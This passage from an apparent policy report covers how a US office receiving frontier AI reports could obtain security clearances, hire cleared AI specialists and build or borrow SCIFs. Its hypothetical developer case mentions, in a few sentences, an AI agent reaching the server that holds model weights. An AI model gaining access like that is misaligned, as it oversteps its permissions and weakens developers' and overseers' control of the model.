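| Whole process, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | 40 and 75 days |
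| Investigation only, all cases | April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days | 15 and 45 days |
| Whole process for defence contractors, all cases | Mid-2026 | 197 days | 243 days | None reported |

The first two rows come from the council's mid-2026 report, which projected little change in the whole process for April to June. The contractor figures are from DCSA, and ClearanceJobs reported them from an advisory committee meeting. Agencies missed every target in the table, though the council has described the targets as aims for the future.

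They also missed an older standard. In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress told agencies to decide 90% of cases within an average of 60 days of receiving a completed application, with no more than 40 days for the investigation and 20 for adjudication. For the fastest 90% of cases between April and June 2026, the council's main report gives investigation times of 49 days for Secret clearances and 67 for Top Secret. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives 40 and 60, so Secret-level investigations may just have met the 2004 limit.

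Clearance cases have become much faster. Top Secret cases took an average of 220 days in July to September 2025, including 168 days for the investigation. The number of pending investigations has also fallen, from about 725,000 in 2018 to about 121,000 by June 2026 according to the council's main report, or over 152,000 according to the supplement. The supplement mentions 27,000 follow-up investigations from continuous vetting, which would explain most of the difference if the main report leaves them out.

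Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. GAO checked 42 statistics on processing times from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. DCSA was supposed to remove the slowest 10% of cases once and average the rest, but it removed the slowest 10% again for each phase, which made every phase look shorter than it was. At one agency, the first phase appeared to take 28 days when the correct figure was 36. DCSA made this mistake from 2020 and corrected it in data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so the improvement on those earlier years is probably bigger than the published figures show.

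A receiving body should still plan for longer waits than the published averages. Its AI specialists are more likely than most federal employees to have foreign relatives, colleagues abroad and complicated finances, so more of them may be in the slowest tenth of cases. The nearest comparison is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that also hires technical staff. It had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

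### Why backlogs form and persist

Demand can rise much faster than DCSA can add investigators. The number of pending investigations fell to 98,000 in January 2026, then began to rise as the military and other agencies submitted more requests. Follow-up investigations prompted by continuous vetting also tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. The government introduced continuous vetting partly to end routine reinvestigations, but investigators now have to divide their time between new applicants and alerts that need a proper inquiry.

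Investigators need training and clearances, so replacing lost investigators takes a long time. In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management ran most investigations, and a contractor did much of its field work. The office dropped the contractor that year after a break-in at the company, and pending cases grew from roughly 190,000 that August to their peak in 2018. DCSA says it had about 15,000 federal and contract staff in 2025, but they also inspect companies, run security training and support counterintelligence.

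Some delays are beyond DCSA's control because it depends on courts, police forces, schools and employers for records. Around 2020, it had a growing number of contractor cases on hold because it couldn't collect some of these records, according to ExecutiveGov. Hiring more investigators does little to speed up such cases.

Faster investigations can also shift the backlog to adjudication. In the contractor figures, the investigation for a Top Secret clearance takes 97 days and adjudication takes 126. DCSA adjudicates most of those cases, but the Commerce Department would adjudicate its own employees. A new office that hired dozens of people at once could therefore create a backlog among the department's adjudicators even if DCSA completed every investigation promptly.

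Old computer systems make it harder to clear staff. The Defense Department began developing the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. DCSA, which took over the project in 2020, missed further deadlines and paused it in early 2024. It now plans to modernise the old systems' code instead of building everything from scratch. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony by a GAO director, put spending on NBIS and the systems it is meant to replace at $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, with another $2.2 billion expected by fiscal 2031.

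Czyz judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, which ends development in fiscal 2027. DCSA had not identified the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, or calculated how likely it was to meet that date. Programme officials replied that identifying such a chain would misrepresent their flexible way of working. That is hard to accept, because the government had postponed at least 46% of NBIS-related milestones between April 2025 and January 2026. Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, told the same hearing that the agency had taken on too many missions and "failed to achieve its core purpose altogether", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

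### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 has changed

The government started the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform programme in 2018. Its first phase tackled the backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Later phases, meant to change the process itself, have gone more slowly. The council first planned to finish in fiscal 2026 and now aims for the end of fiscal 2028.

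Continuous vetting is the biggest change so far. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies are moving from five levels of investigation to three. The FBI became the first to investigate under the new standards in April, and all investigating agencies should follow by the end of fiscal 2027. A simpler questionnaire is due to replace the old forms, but applicants completed only a little over 300 of the new questionnaires between April and June.

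Automation has made some decisions quicker. By mid-2026, 39 of 68 agencies used eVetting, which approves straightforward cases without a manual review. In 2025 it approved more than 102,000 cases, saving an estimated 41 days on each one. An AI researcher with foreign collaborators would probably still need a human adjudicator. Investigations still averaged 57 or 82 days in the period when DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) reported officials' larger claims for AI, so the speed in that title can't describe the typical case from start to finish.

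In 2024 and 2025, a DCSA team of investigators, adjudicators and vetting specialists looked for steps that delayed cases. Pending investigations fell 24% between September 2024 and April 2025, and Smith (2025) reports that DCSA credited the team's changes. The reduction happened without the new computer system, so better management alone can help shorten the queue, though it can't protect DCSA from the next surge.

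### What a fall in completions would do

A queueing rule known as Little's law gives a rough estimate of the wait:

**Average wait in days ≈ cases pending ÷ cases completed per day**

DCSA handled about 399,000 moderate-level and 142,000 high-level investigations in the year to March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for January to March. That is 541,000 in total, or about 1,480 a day. At that rate, the estimated wait for an investigation is 82 days with 121,000 pending, or 103 days using the supplement's count of 152,000.

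The average for completed cases, weighted by the number of cases at each level, was lower, at about 64 days. The pending count may include types of case that the yearly volume leaves out, and some recent arrivals are not yet in the completed averages. The rule is better for showing the effect of a change than for predicting one person's wait.

Now let completions fall by 20%, perhaps because DCSA loses investigators, while about 1,480 new cases still arrive every day.

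| Time | Pending | Completed per day | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 121,000 | 1,480 | 82 days |
| Immediately after | 121,000 | 1,190 | 102 days |
| Six months later | 175,000 | 1,190 | 148 days |
| One year later | 229,000 | 1,190 | 193 days |
| After completions recover | 229,000 | 1,480 | 155 days |

The wait immediately rises by a quarter, then keeps growing because almost 300 more cases arrive each day than DCSA finishes. After a year it has more than doubled. If DCSA returns to its old rate of work, the backlog stops growing, but the extra 108,000 cases remain. To clear them within another year, DCSA would have to work 20% faster than it did before the slowdown.

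A receiving body can apply early, submit complete forms and ask for priority, but it has almost no influence over the length of DCSA's investigation queue. Even 200 new hires would require fewer investigations than DCSA now takes in each day.

### Shortcuts and their limits

The quickest option is a preliminary determination, in which an agency reviews the application, fingerprints and a few high-value records, then lets the person start work while the investigation continues. Between April and June 2026, these decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-level posts and 24 for high-level ones, though many agencies did not report figures. The supplement estimates that about 80% of workers don't have to wait for the final decision. A preliminary determination alone does not allow access to classified information, but the Commerce analyst could start on reports marked CUI.

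Agencies can grant an interim clearance, which gives temporary access during an investigation. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in 1995, allows this only for identified categories of information that the job requires. If the investigation goes badly, the agency must withdraw access at once, but the person may already have read a great deal. A receiving body could reasonably let someone with an interim Secret clearance work on a single incident, but should reserve work comparing every company's security for people whose investigations are complete.

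Hiring someone who already has a clearance should be faster still. Agencies must generally accept each other's clearance decisions, and the Director of National Intelligence's rules give them five business days to do so in ordinary cases. They can refuse if, for example, the earlier clearance was temporary or new information raises doubts.

Transfers within the Defense Department take up to two days, according to the council's supplement, but the council doesn't yet have comparable figures for moves between departments. GAO reported in 2024 that the government lacked reliable data on how often agencies honoured one another's clearances. Hiring at intelligence agencies takes nine to twelve months on average, and already having a clearance "may not speed up the process", according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. A transferred clearance doesn't automatically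 include SCI access. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also delay a move, contractors told DCSA at the meeting ClearanceJobs covered.

One-time access suits emergencies. Defense Department rules let a senior official give a cleared person short-term access to information one level above their clearance, but not to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). An engineer with a Secret clearance could use it to read one Top Secret warning about a flaw in a developer's systems. It wouldn't help with quarterly reports, or with an expert who has no clearance.

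Borrowing cleared staff is the best way to open an office quickly. The NSA, the Defense Department and the Energy Department's laboratories already employ people with Top Secret clearances, including some who understand AI. A borrowed employee can start as soon as both agencies agree and the new office confirms which reports the person needs to see. But the home agency can take the person back, and companies may object to intelligence officers reading documents that the companies were legally required to send to a civilian office. Borrowed staff would be most useful at the start as the first readers of new submissions, because that job requires a clearance from the day the first report arrives.

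## Hiring AI specialists who can hold a clearance

A receiving body needs at least a few employees who have both a clearance and experience training AI models. An analyst borrowed from the NSA could read Larkfield's report on her first day because she already has a clearance, but she could still misread it, since most people with clearances have never trained a model. Most people who have trained one work for companies, and many of them are foreign citizens or own valuable shares.

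### What a generalist would miss

Suppose Larkfield reports that AI systems designed 70% of its experiments, up from 50% the quarter before. A generalist can see that the figure rose, but someone who has run experiments at an AI company would ask how Larkfield counted the experiments. AI might have designed 700 small variations on earlier experiments that used a tenth of the computing power, while people designed the 300 large experiments that shaped the next model. The figure could also be too low, because Larkfield's records may list a researcher as the designer even when AI proposed the idea and the researcher only approved it.

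Test scores can mislead in similar ways. The Institute for Progress (IFP) explains in its cost estimate for CAISI's work that a model's performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software and tools around it. A reader who doesn't ask about the scaffolding can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's working to learn whether it found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

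The most detailed study of how to recruit AI specialists who can hold a clearance is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). It draws on interviews with people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits about bringing AI experts into government within days or weeks of a crisis. A body that receives reports on frontier AI needs several of the skills the study lists. Specialists in model evaluation can trace bad behaviour to a model's training or instructions, and security engineers can judge how well a company guards its model weights. Other specialists understand how companies track computing power or keep a model under control.

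Cleared cybersecurity staff have only some of these skills. LawAI's interviewees said the government has plenty of cyber talent but few people who also know AI. A cyber analyst would understand how Larkfield's agent reached the server that holds the weights, but might not ask whether its training made another attempt likely. Hiring teams often lack AI knowledge too, and officials who sort applicants by qualifications may reject good researchers who have only a bachelor's degree.

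### The rules that shrink the pool

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, but naturalised citizens are equally eligible. Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular project. The agency needs a compelling reason, and it can share only what the United States would release to that person's country. This exception might allow a British researcher to help with one investigation, but it doesn't suit a permanent analyst. The citizenship rule excludes a large share of the field. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to White House figures that LawAI cites.

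**Foreign relatives and contacts.** Under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could use a relationship to pressure the applicant, so the country and the closeness of the relationship matter a great deal. The directive doesn't limit how many foreign relatives or friends an applicant may have, and it doesn't bar dual citizens. An agency head or delegate can waive even a serious concern if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs it. Other agencies don't have to accept a clearance granted with a waiver, so the specialist may have trouble changing jobs.

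**Drug use.** The Bond Amendment, a federal law, forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs or is addicted to them, and agency heads can't waive it. The directive covers past use but sets no fixed period of abstinence. LawAI found that agencies often reject people who used drugs in the year before they applied, even if the drug was marijuana and their state allows it. Interviewees said some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook use from several years ago. Agencies sometimes grant waivers for past use, but without consistent standards.

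**Company shares.** It is a crime for federal employees to work personally and substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or outside employer. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or rights to future shares, and those rights can create a conflict before the employee owns the shares. An analyst with shares in an AI company would have to sell them or avoid working on that company's reports, and perhaps on some of its rivals' reports too. The official who appoints her can waive the rule if her stake is too small to affect her judgement. A general exemption for small holdings covers publicly traded shares but not shares in private companies.

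After leaving government, officials can never represent anyone before it on a specific matter, such as an investigation, in which they were substantially involved. LawAI notes that MIT's lawyers read this rule broadly, so staff returning from government cannot work on the same matter at all.

The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at about $195,200 in 2025, while leading researchers at frontier companies could earn millions. NIST can pay senior scientists more through special posts, and Congress could authorise higher salaries for a new office, but neither would come close to what the companies pay their best people.

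LawAI found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Top Secret clearances took an average of five months in early 2026, so a candidate could wait eight to eleven months if the department doesn't start the clearance until it has finished hiring. Interim clearances can save several months, but one expert told LawAI that some agencies restrict them so tightly that they are of little use. The department can shorten the wait without a waiver by starting the clearance as soon as it makes a conditional offer.

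### Ways into government

LawAI compared hiring routes for experts who would serve for days, weeks or perhaps a few months. A receiving body also needs permanent staff, so some routes that work well in a crisis are a poor fit for it. The hiring times below exclude the time needed to obtain a clearance.

| Route | Who qualifies | How long it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Qualified applicants for jobs with a declared shortage or critical need, including some AI jobs | A few days in rare cases, usually longer | Ordinary pay and full conflict rules |
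| Schedule A, a group of exceptions to normal hiring | Depends on the exception; most admit company staff | Weeks to months | The "critical hiring need" exception allows 60 days a year at most |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days there | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Closed to staff of for-profit companies |
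| Expert or consultant post | Specialists from any employer | Potentially quick, but internal reviews can slow it | Can't do regular employees' work |
| Special government employee status | Appointees who expect to serve up to 130 days a year | No separate time; an agency adds the status to another route | Eases only some conflict rules |
| Contractor | Staff of an organisation with a suitable contract | Weeks to two months under an existing contract, longer for a new one | Can't make government decisions |
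| Detailee | Employees of other federal agencies | As soon as both agencies agree | The home agency can take the person back |
| Reserve corps (proposed) | Experts from any sector whom the government has cleared in advance | Days, if it works as planned | Doesn't exist yet |

Expert posts are open to company staff, who can waive government pay and keep their company salaries. But regulations forbid agencies to use these posts for regular employees' work or to cover staff shortages, so a receiving body can't use them for reading reports, which is its regular work. A consultant could help design the reporting form or advise on an unusual incident.

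Special government employees can draw a company salary while the government pays them. This would make it easier to recruit from frontier companies, but developers might reasonably object to a rival's employee reading their reports.

Contractors can analyse reports and recommend a response, but officials must make the decisions and know enough to challenge the advice. An office's first few specialists therefore have to be employees. Most of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees don't apply to a contractor's staff, so the office would need to write its own limits on shareholdings and outside work into the contract.

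An Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment could bring in a researcher from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended once, by up to two more. The lending organisation can keep paying the researcher's salary, but it can also end the assignment at any time. If it works with AI developers, it may have its own conflicts of interest.

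LawAI considers federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND the most accessible source of specialists in the near term, because more of their staff are citizens with clearances. IFP describes assignments from such centres and details from other agencies as piecemeal solutions that are insufficient even for a limited version of CAISI. A new receiving body should probably hire a core of permanent staff directly and use borrowed specialists while those hires wait for clearances.

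### A reserve cleared in advance

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would choose experts, give them clearances before any emergency and train them with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs and serve for up to 130 days a year. The corps could be part of the White House, NIST, the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security, though some researchers at frontier companies told LawAI that Homeland Security's reputation would make them less likely to join.

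Past experience is discouraging. During the Cold War, the government recruited business executives to a National Defense Executive Reserve but never activated it. A 1983 federal audit found low membership, inconsistent training and little funding. Homeland Security's AI Corps, made up of regular employees, hired about 50 people in 2024, and some have since left. A new reserve would need steady funding and regular exercises even in years without an emergency, and agencies find both hard to defend when budgets are tight.

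The reserve would help more with incidents than with quarterly reports. If another Larkfield agent reached the weights tonight, a reservist who had worked on similar systems could start tomorrow. But a reservist from a competing company who read about Larkfield's new training method could hardly forget it after returning to work. LawAI suggests barriers to keep people from seeing information that would create a conflict of interest. The office would have to decide before an emergency which companies' employees could read which reports.

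### CAISI's losses and the cost of replacing them

CAISI has attracted strong specialists, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who leads its work on AI safety. It had slightly over 20 staff as of November 2025, according to LawAI. Its posts are federal jobs, which normally require US citizenship even for unclassified work.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

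The centre has also had other departures, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. If CAISI still had about 20 staff, these three would be roughly one in seven.

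A researcher who gives up company shares and waits months for a clearance might still lose the job because of a former employer, and no clearance waiver protects against that. Congress could make the office more stable by establishing it in law, but the White House could still remove a director it disliked.

IFP recommends a budget of about $84 million for a properly staffed CAISI with 184 people. It assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical post, or about $350,000 with benefits and other employment costs, which comes to $64.4 million for all 184. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and 18% of the resulting sum for contracts, grants and computing. By the same calculation, the $27 million that the president requested for fiscal 2027 would support about 59 people.

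A receiving body that read reports but didn't test models could be much smaller. Twenty specialists would cost about $7 million a year at IFP's rate, excluding secure rooms and networks. IFP uses the same salary for every post, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. An office of mostly experienced specialists would probably pay more per person.

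### How Britain recruits

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and staff than CAISI, and it can recruit from more countries.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Slightly over 20 (November 2025) | More than three times CAISI's number (mid-2026) |
| Annual budget | $10 million appropriated, or about $15 million with a temporary loan (2026) | Roughly $80–90 million, from the published ratios (2026) |
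| Pay for technical staff | Up to about $195,200 on the ordinary Washington scale (2025) | About £65,000 to £145,000 in job adverts (2025) |
| Nationality | US citizens, with narrow exceptions | Applicants of any nationality encouraged, though some posts may be restricted (2025) |
| Vetting | Clearance if the post involves classified information | Basic checks before starting, with higher vetting for some posts (2025) |

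Published ratios of the British budget to CAISI's differ mainly because sources count CAISI's money differently. Transformer included that year's share of the loan and put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation.

Britain's advantage probably owes more to its nationality rules than to its salaries. Its top advertised salary was worth about $190,000 at 2025 exchange rates, close to the ordinary American maximum. The British civil service is generally open to Irish citizens and to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, including Canadians and Indians, and the institute has invited applications from people outside those groups. British vetting officers usually want about five years of residence before they grant the Security Check that allows regular access to Secret material, but a foreign researcher can start on less sensitive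 work and qualify later.

The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, Transformer reports. But the institute mainly tests models, and it doesn't receive compulsory reports from the whole industry. An office that held information about every developer's weaknesses would have more reason than the institute to restrict some posts by nationality.

### Whether looser rules would help spies

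LawAI wants agencies to agree on how they treat past drug use, and to consider a shorter look-back period for AI specialists whose expertise is critical. It also proposes formal waivers when an agency documents its need for someone's skills and the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. It argues that many of these specialists already handle sensitive information at their companies.

That argument understates what a receiving body would hold. An analyst there might know the weaknesses of five companies, which would give foreign intelligence services more reason to approach the analyst than a Larkfield engineer, who knows only Larkfield's secrets. Counterintelligence officers could fairly object to lower standards for the analyst's job.

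The objection is weak for past drug use. Applicants who have told investigators the truth are much harder to blackmail, and occasional use several years ago is a poor predictor of whether someone will follow security rules now. The government could set one look-back period for all agencies and still refuse to clear current users. It is uncertain how much this would help, because LawAI relies on interviews and doesn't estimate how many specialists the present rules exclude.

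Relaxing the rules on foreign contacts, which LawAI doesn't propose in any detail, would be riskier. Even if an applicant tells investigators about a parent abroad, that country's police could still threaten the parent. Secret business ties are also a danger. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. But screening for foreign ties would miss someone like Robert Hanssen, an American-born FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, largely for money.

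The government should therefore keep the test for foreign pressure but apply it with more knowledge of AI research. Adjudicators need to know that researchers routinely write papers with people abroad whom they barely know, so that reviews can focus on close relatives, foreign income and undisclosed jobs. Adjudicators can also grant a clearance with conditions, for example by letting an analyst with a brother in Shanghai study one developer's incident reports but not the comparison of every company's security.

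## Building or borrowing secure rooms

Even with her clearance, the analyst can read the intelligence agency's page on Larkfield only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which her office must build or borrow. Most of what a receiving body holds can stay in simpler rooms.

### Three kinds of room

An ordinary office is good enough for CUI if staff can stop outsiders from seeing the reports or overhearing conversations about them. When no authorised person is watching the reports, they have to be behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked door or drawer.

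Secret papers need a safe approved by the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency. A cleared analyst can read them in an office, as long as she keeps them away from anyone who lacks the clearance or the need to know. To leave them on desks or shelves overnight, an agency needs an approved open-storage room in a building with other layers of security, plus either an inspection every four hours or an alarm that brings a response within 30 minutes.

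The rule is stricter for SCI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires staff to store, process, use and discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF, under Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010).

Larkfield's own four documents don't need a SCIF, because three are CUI and the fourth is Secret. A receiving body could therefore start work with a controlled office and a few safes, and borrow a SCIF when it occasionally needs to read intelligence.

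### From sponsor to construction

An intelligence agency must sponsor a SCIF. Only the head of such an agency, or one official the head names, can accredit the room. This accrediting official can delegate the decision on a particular SCIF but remains responsible for it. The Commerce Department would have to go through another agency to get a SCIF, as it would to get SCI access for its staff.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends a bill that would put an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside Commerce. The office's staff might help the department find a sponsor, but the committee's summary doesn't mention any power to accredit rooms.

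The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets out the construction rules. The accrediting official and a site security manager first assess the risks, including who else occupies the building and its neighbours. They also need to know how the office will use the room. Staff must lock everything in safes before leaving a closed-storage room, but can leave material out in an open-storage room. A closed-storage room where nobody discusses SCI needs no soundproofing or protection against forced entry, but analysts would have to use another SCIF to discuss the material.

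Once the accrediting official has approved the concept, the site security manager writes a construction security plan. It covers who may work on the site, how guards check them, how suppliers ship and store materials, and who may see the drawings. The official must approve this plan before the department awards a construction contract. American companies should do the work, preferably with US citizens, though they can also employ permanent residents. The manager inspects the site during construction and reports any breach of the plan within three business days.

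### Walls, alarms and stray signals

The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, with sound-absorbing material between the studs. It runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, so voices can't carry through the gap above the ceiling tiles. Someone outside might faintly hear loud speech but shouldn't be able to understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing need better soundproofing.

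An open-storage SCIF in a building without other layers of security also needs steel mesh or plywood inside its walls to resist a break-in. Most ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches need bars or grilles, and windows must not open.

The last person to leave locks the door and arms the alarm. If it goes off, guards or police must reach the room within 15 minutes, or within five if it is an open-storage room in a building that isn't well protected. Someone with SCI access must then arrive, normally within 60 minutes of the alarm, to inspect the room and reset the system. In an office with six such employees, each would be on call about one week in six. If the alarm breaks, they may have to staff the room around the clock until a technician repairs it.

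Computers and cables give off faint radio signals that an eavesdropper might be able to read. The government calls this branch of security TEMPEST. A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the plans and recommends protection, such as foil in the walls or breaks in metal pipes. Some sponsors leave less to the specialist's judgement. The Navy, for example, made radio-frequency protection mandatory in all its new SCIFs in January 2023, according to slides from its construction command, NAVFAC (2024).

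### Accreditation and later inspections

Before accrediting the room, the official or a delegate inspects it and reviews the construction security plan, a detailed checklist of the finished facility, the operating procedures and the emergency plan. The official can also order a search for hidden listening devices. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by SCIF designers at the engineering firm AECOM, describes an interim accreditation stage that includes testing, installing the computers and furniture, and completing the checklist. A final review follows.

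The accreditation letter states whether the room is for open or closed storage and whether people may discuss SCI there, so staff can't hold SCI meetings in a room approved only for reading.

The room's security officer inspects it every year. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) also requires the sponsor to re-evaluate it at least every five years. The room needs a new accreditation under current standards after a major alteration, an increase in the threat or a change in the sensitivity of the work. A receiving body that expects to grow should therefore plan for the extra seats from the start.

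### Where projects go wrong

If an office signs a lease or orders materials before consulting the accrediting official, the official may later reject the location or ask for different walls, which can be expensive. For this reason, *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, recommends involving the official, the TEMPEST specialist and the site security manager early.

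Brown and colleagues advise designers to put every requirement into the drawings, because a contractor told only to "build to ICD 705" has to interpret the rules. A mistake inside a finished wall is hard to inspect and costly to correct.

Asking for a waiver can also cause delay. The sponsoring agency's head, or a senior official other than the accrediting official, must approve any waiver, and ODNI's *ICS 705-1* reserves waivers for extraordinary circumstances. Building a room to a higher standard than the rules require also needs a waiver. Other intelligence agencies are automatically required to accept a SCIF only if it has no waivers.

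A new office may also have to compete for inspectors and specialist builders over the next two years. According to Brown and colleagues, an ODNI memo of January 2025 ended the practice of re-accrediting SCIFs under older standards. The memo gave agencies until the end of 2025 to identify the upgrades their SCIFs needed and until the end of 2028 to finish them. An office that plans to borrow an older room should ask whether the host will have to close it for this work.

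### What a SCIF costs

The directive and its technical specifications don't set a price per square foot or a standard construction time. Cost and construction time depend heavily on the building. An office inside a guarded federal compound may be able to use simpler walls and a slower alarm response, while one in a shared commercial tower may have to pay for more protection.

Preparing the space can add to the price of a secure room. In 2018 GAO reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $43,000 on a soundproof booth for its administrator's phone calls. The booth itself cost about $25,000, and most of the rest went on preparing the space. The booth was only for phone calls, so the total isn't an estimate for a SCIF where several analysts could read and store reports.

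Congress has asked for better figures on the cost of complying with Directive 705. The Senate's version of the 2026 intelligence authorisation bill would have required the Director of National Intelligence to estimate this cost, according to *Senate Report 119-51*. The final law, part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), gave the task to the head of each intelligence agency. The estimates were due by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the law took effect on 18 December 2025.

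The agencies must send the estimates to congressional committees but don't have to publish them. Even if every agency met the deadline, the estimates would be only a rough guide for a new Commerce office, because they cover intelligence agencies' own SCIFs. The same law required the Director to plan a single system for tracking accreditations that would let applicants check the status of their rooms. Until such a system exists, the office should ask its sponsor for a written schedule before committing to an opening date.

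### Four ways to get a room

| Option | Time | Cost | Control | Daily access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a SCIF | Probably the longest | Design, construction, alarms and upkeep | The office runs the room under its sponsor's rules | Whenever staff need it |
| Lease space in a shared SCIF | Shorter if the space is already accredited | Rent, plus any changes | The operator runs the building, and other tenants work nearby | Depends on the lease |
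| Sign a co-use agreement with another agency | Probably the shortest if the room suits the work | Any changes the tenant needs, and perhaps a share of running costs | The host's sponsor stays in charge of security | Depends on the host's own needs |
| Install a modular unit | Saves some construction time but still needs accreditation | The unit, site preparation, alarms and upkeep | Same as a built SCIF | Whenever staff need it |

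A co-use agreement lets one organisation work in another's SCIF. Each side's accrediting official or delegate signs it, so Commerce would probably still need an intelligence agency to act on its behalf. The tenant accepts the host's accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs. If the tenant wants to use the host's computers, the official responsible for those computers must approve.

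The host's employees may hold the right clearances but have no need to know what Larkfield reported. The tenant should therefore have its own safe and, if possible, a separate room with a door. Developers will also want to know which agency is the host.

Leasing a shared facility from a private company raises the same privacy problem. The lease provides floor space, but the office still needs a government sponsor and approval to use the room for its own SCI. A co-use agreement for a contractor's facility must have an end date, so the office could lose its reading room if nobody renews the agreement in time.

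The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they advertise modular units as ready for accreditation without changes. The accrediting official still has to assess the site, the alarms and the finished room.

The official can accredit a temporary secure working area for up to 12 months. Staff can handle SCI there for less than 40 hours a month, but they can't store it there. The room needs no special construction unless people will discuss SCI in it, in which case it must meet the soundproofing rules. A new office could use such a room while it negotiates a co-use agreement, if the papers can be stored in a nearby SCIF.

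### How many reports a room can handle

A simple formula gives the room's capacity:

**Reports per month = seats × opening hours × share of time spent reading ÷ reading hours per report**

Suppose six reports a month contain SCI and each takes 12 hours to read, including a second reader's check. One office has its own four-seat SCIF, open eight hours a day for 20 days a month. Another borrows a room of the same size for two four-hour sessions a week. In both rooms, analysts spend three-quarters of the opening hours reading and lose the rest to meetings, visitors and locking up. Then an incident triples the number of reports to 18 for one month.

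| | Borrowed room | Own room |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours per month | 32 | 160 |
| Hours of reading across four seats | 96 | 480 |
| Reports it can handle per month | 8 | 40 |
| Reports left unread after the incident month | 10 | 0 |
| Time to clear them once the load returns to normal | 5 months | None |

The borrowed room is adequate in an ordinary month, but clearing the backlog from one bad month takes five months. More seats would help only if the office had more cleared readers. Longer hours would help more, since reading the 18 reports at four seats takes 72 opening hours. A temporary working area couldn't open for that long because it is limited to 40 hours.

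The average also doesn't show delays within the week. If the borrowed room opens only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, an intelligence warning that arrives on Thursday evening cannot be read until Tuesday. The co-use agreement should therefore guarantee access at any hour during an emergency, even if the host has to cancel a meeting.

The office has far more space in its own room than it needs. Its 18 reports would take 216 hours to read, so two analysts working full time in the SCIF could finish them in about a month. Two seats would be enough if the room were open every day.

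### Working in Washington and San Francisco

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and other developers are nearby. A branch office there would make it easier to hire specialists who won't move to Washington and to interview a developer's engineers soon after an incident. But most of those engineers have no clearance, so its staff would interview them in an ordinary conference room.

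A controlled office for CUI and a safe for Secret papers would cover most of the branch's work. The receiving body could keep its SCIF in Washington, near the intelligence agencies that would supply most of the SCI. A second SCIF would need its own alarm response and employees on call at night, which would be hard for a branch of three or four people.

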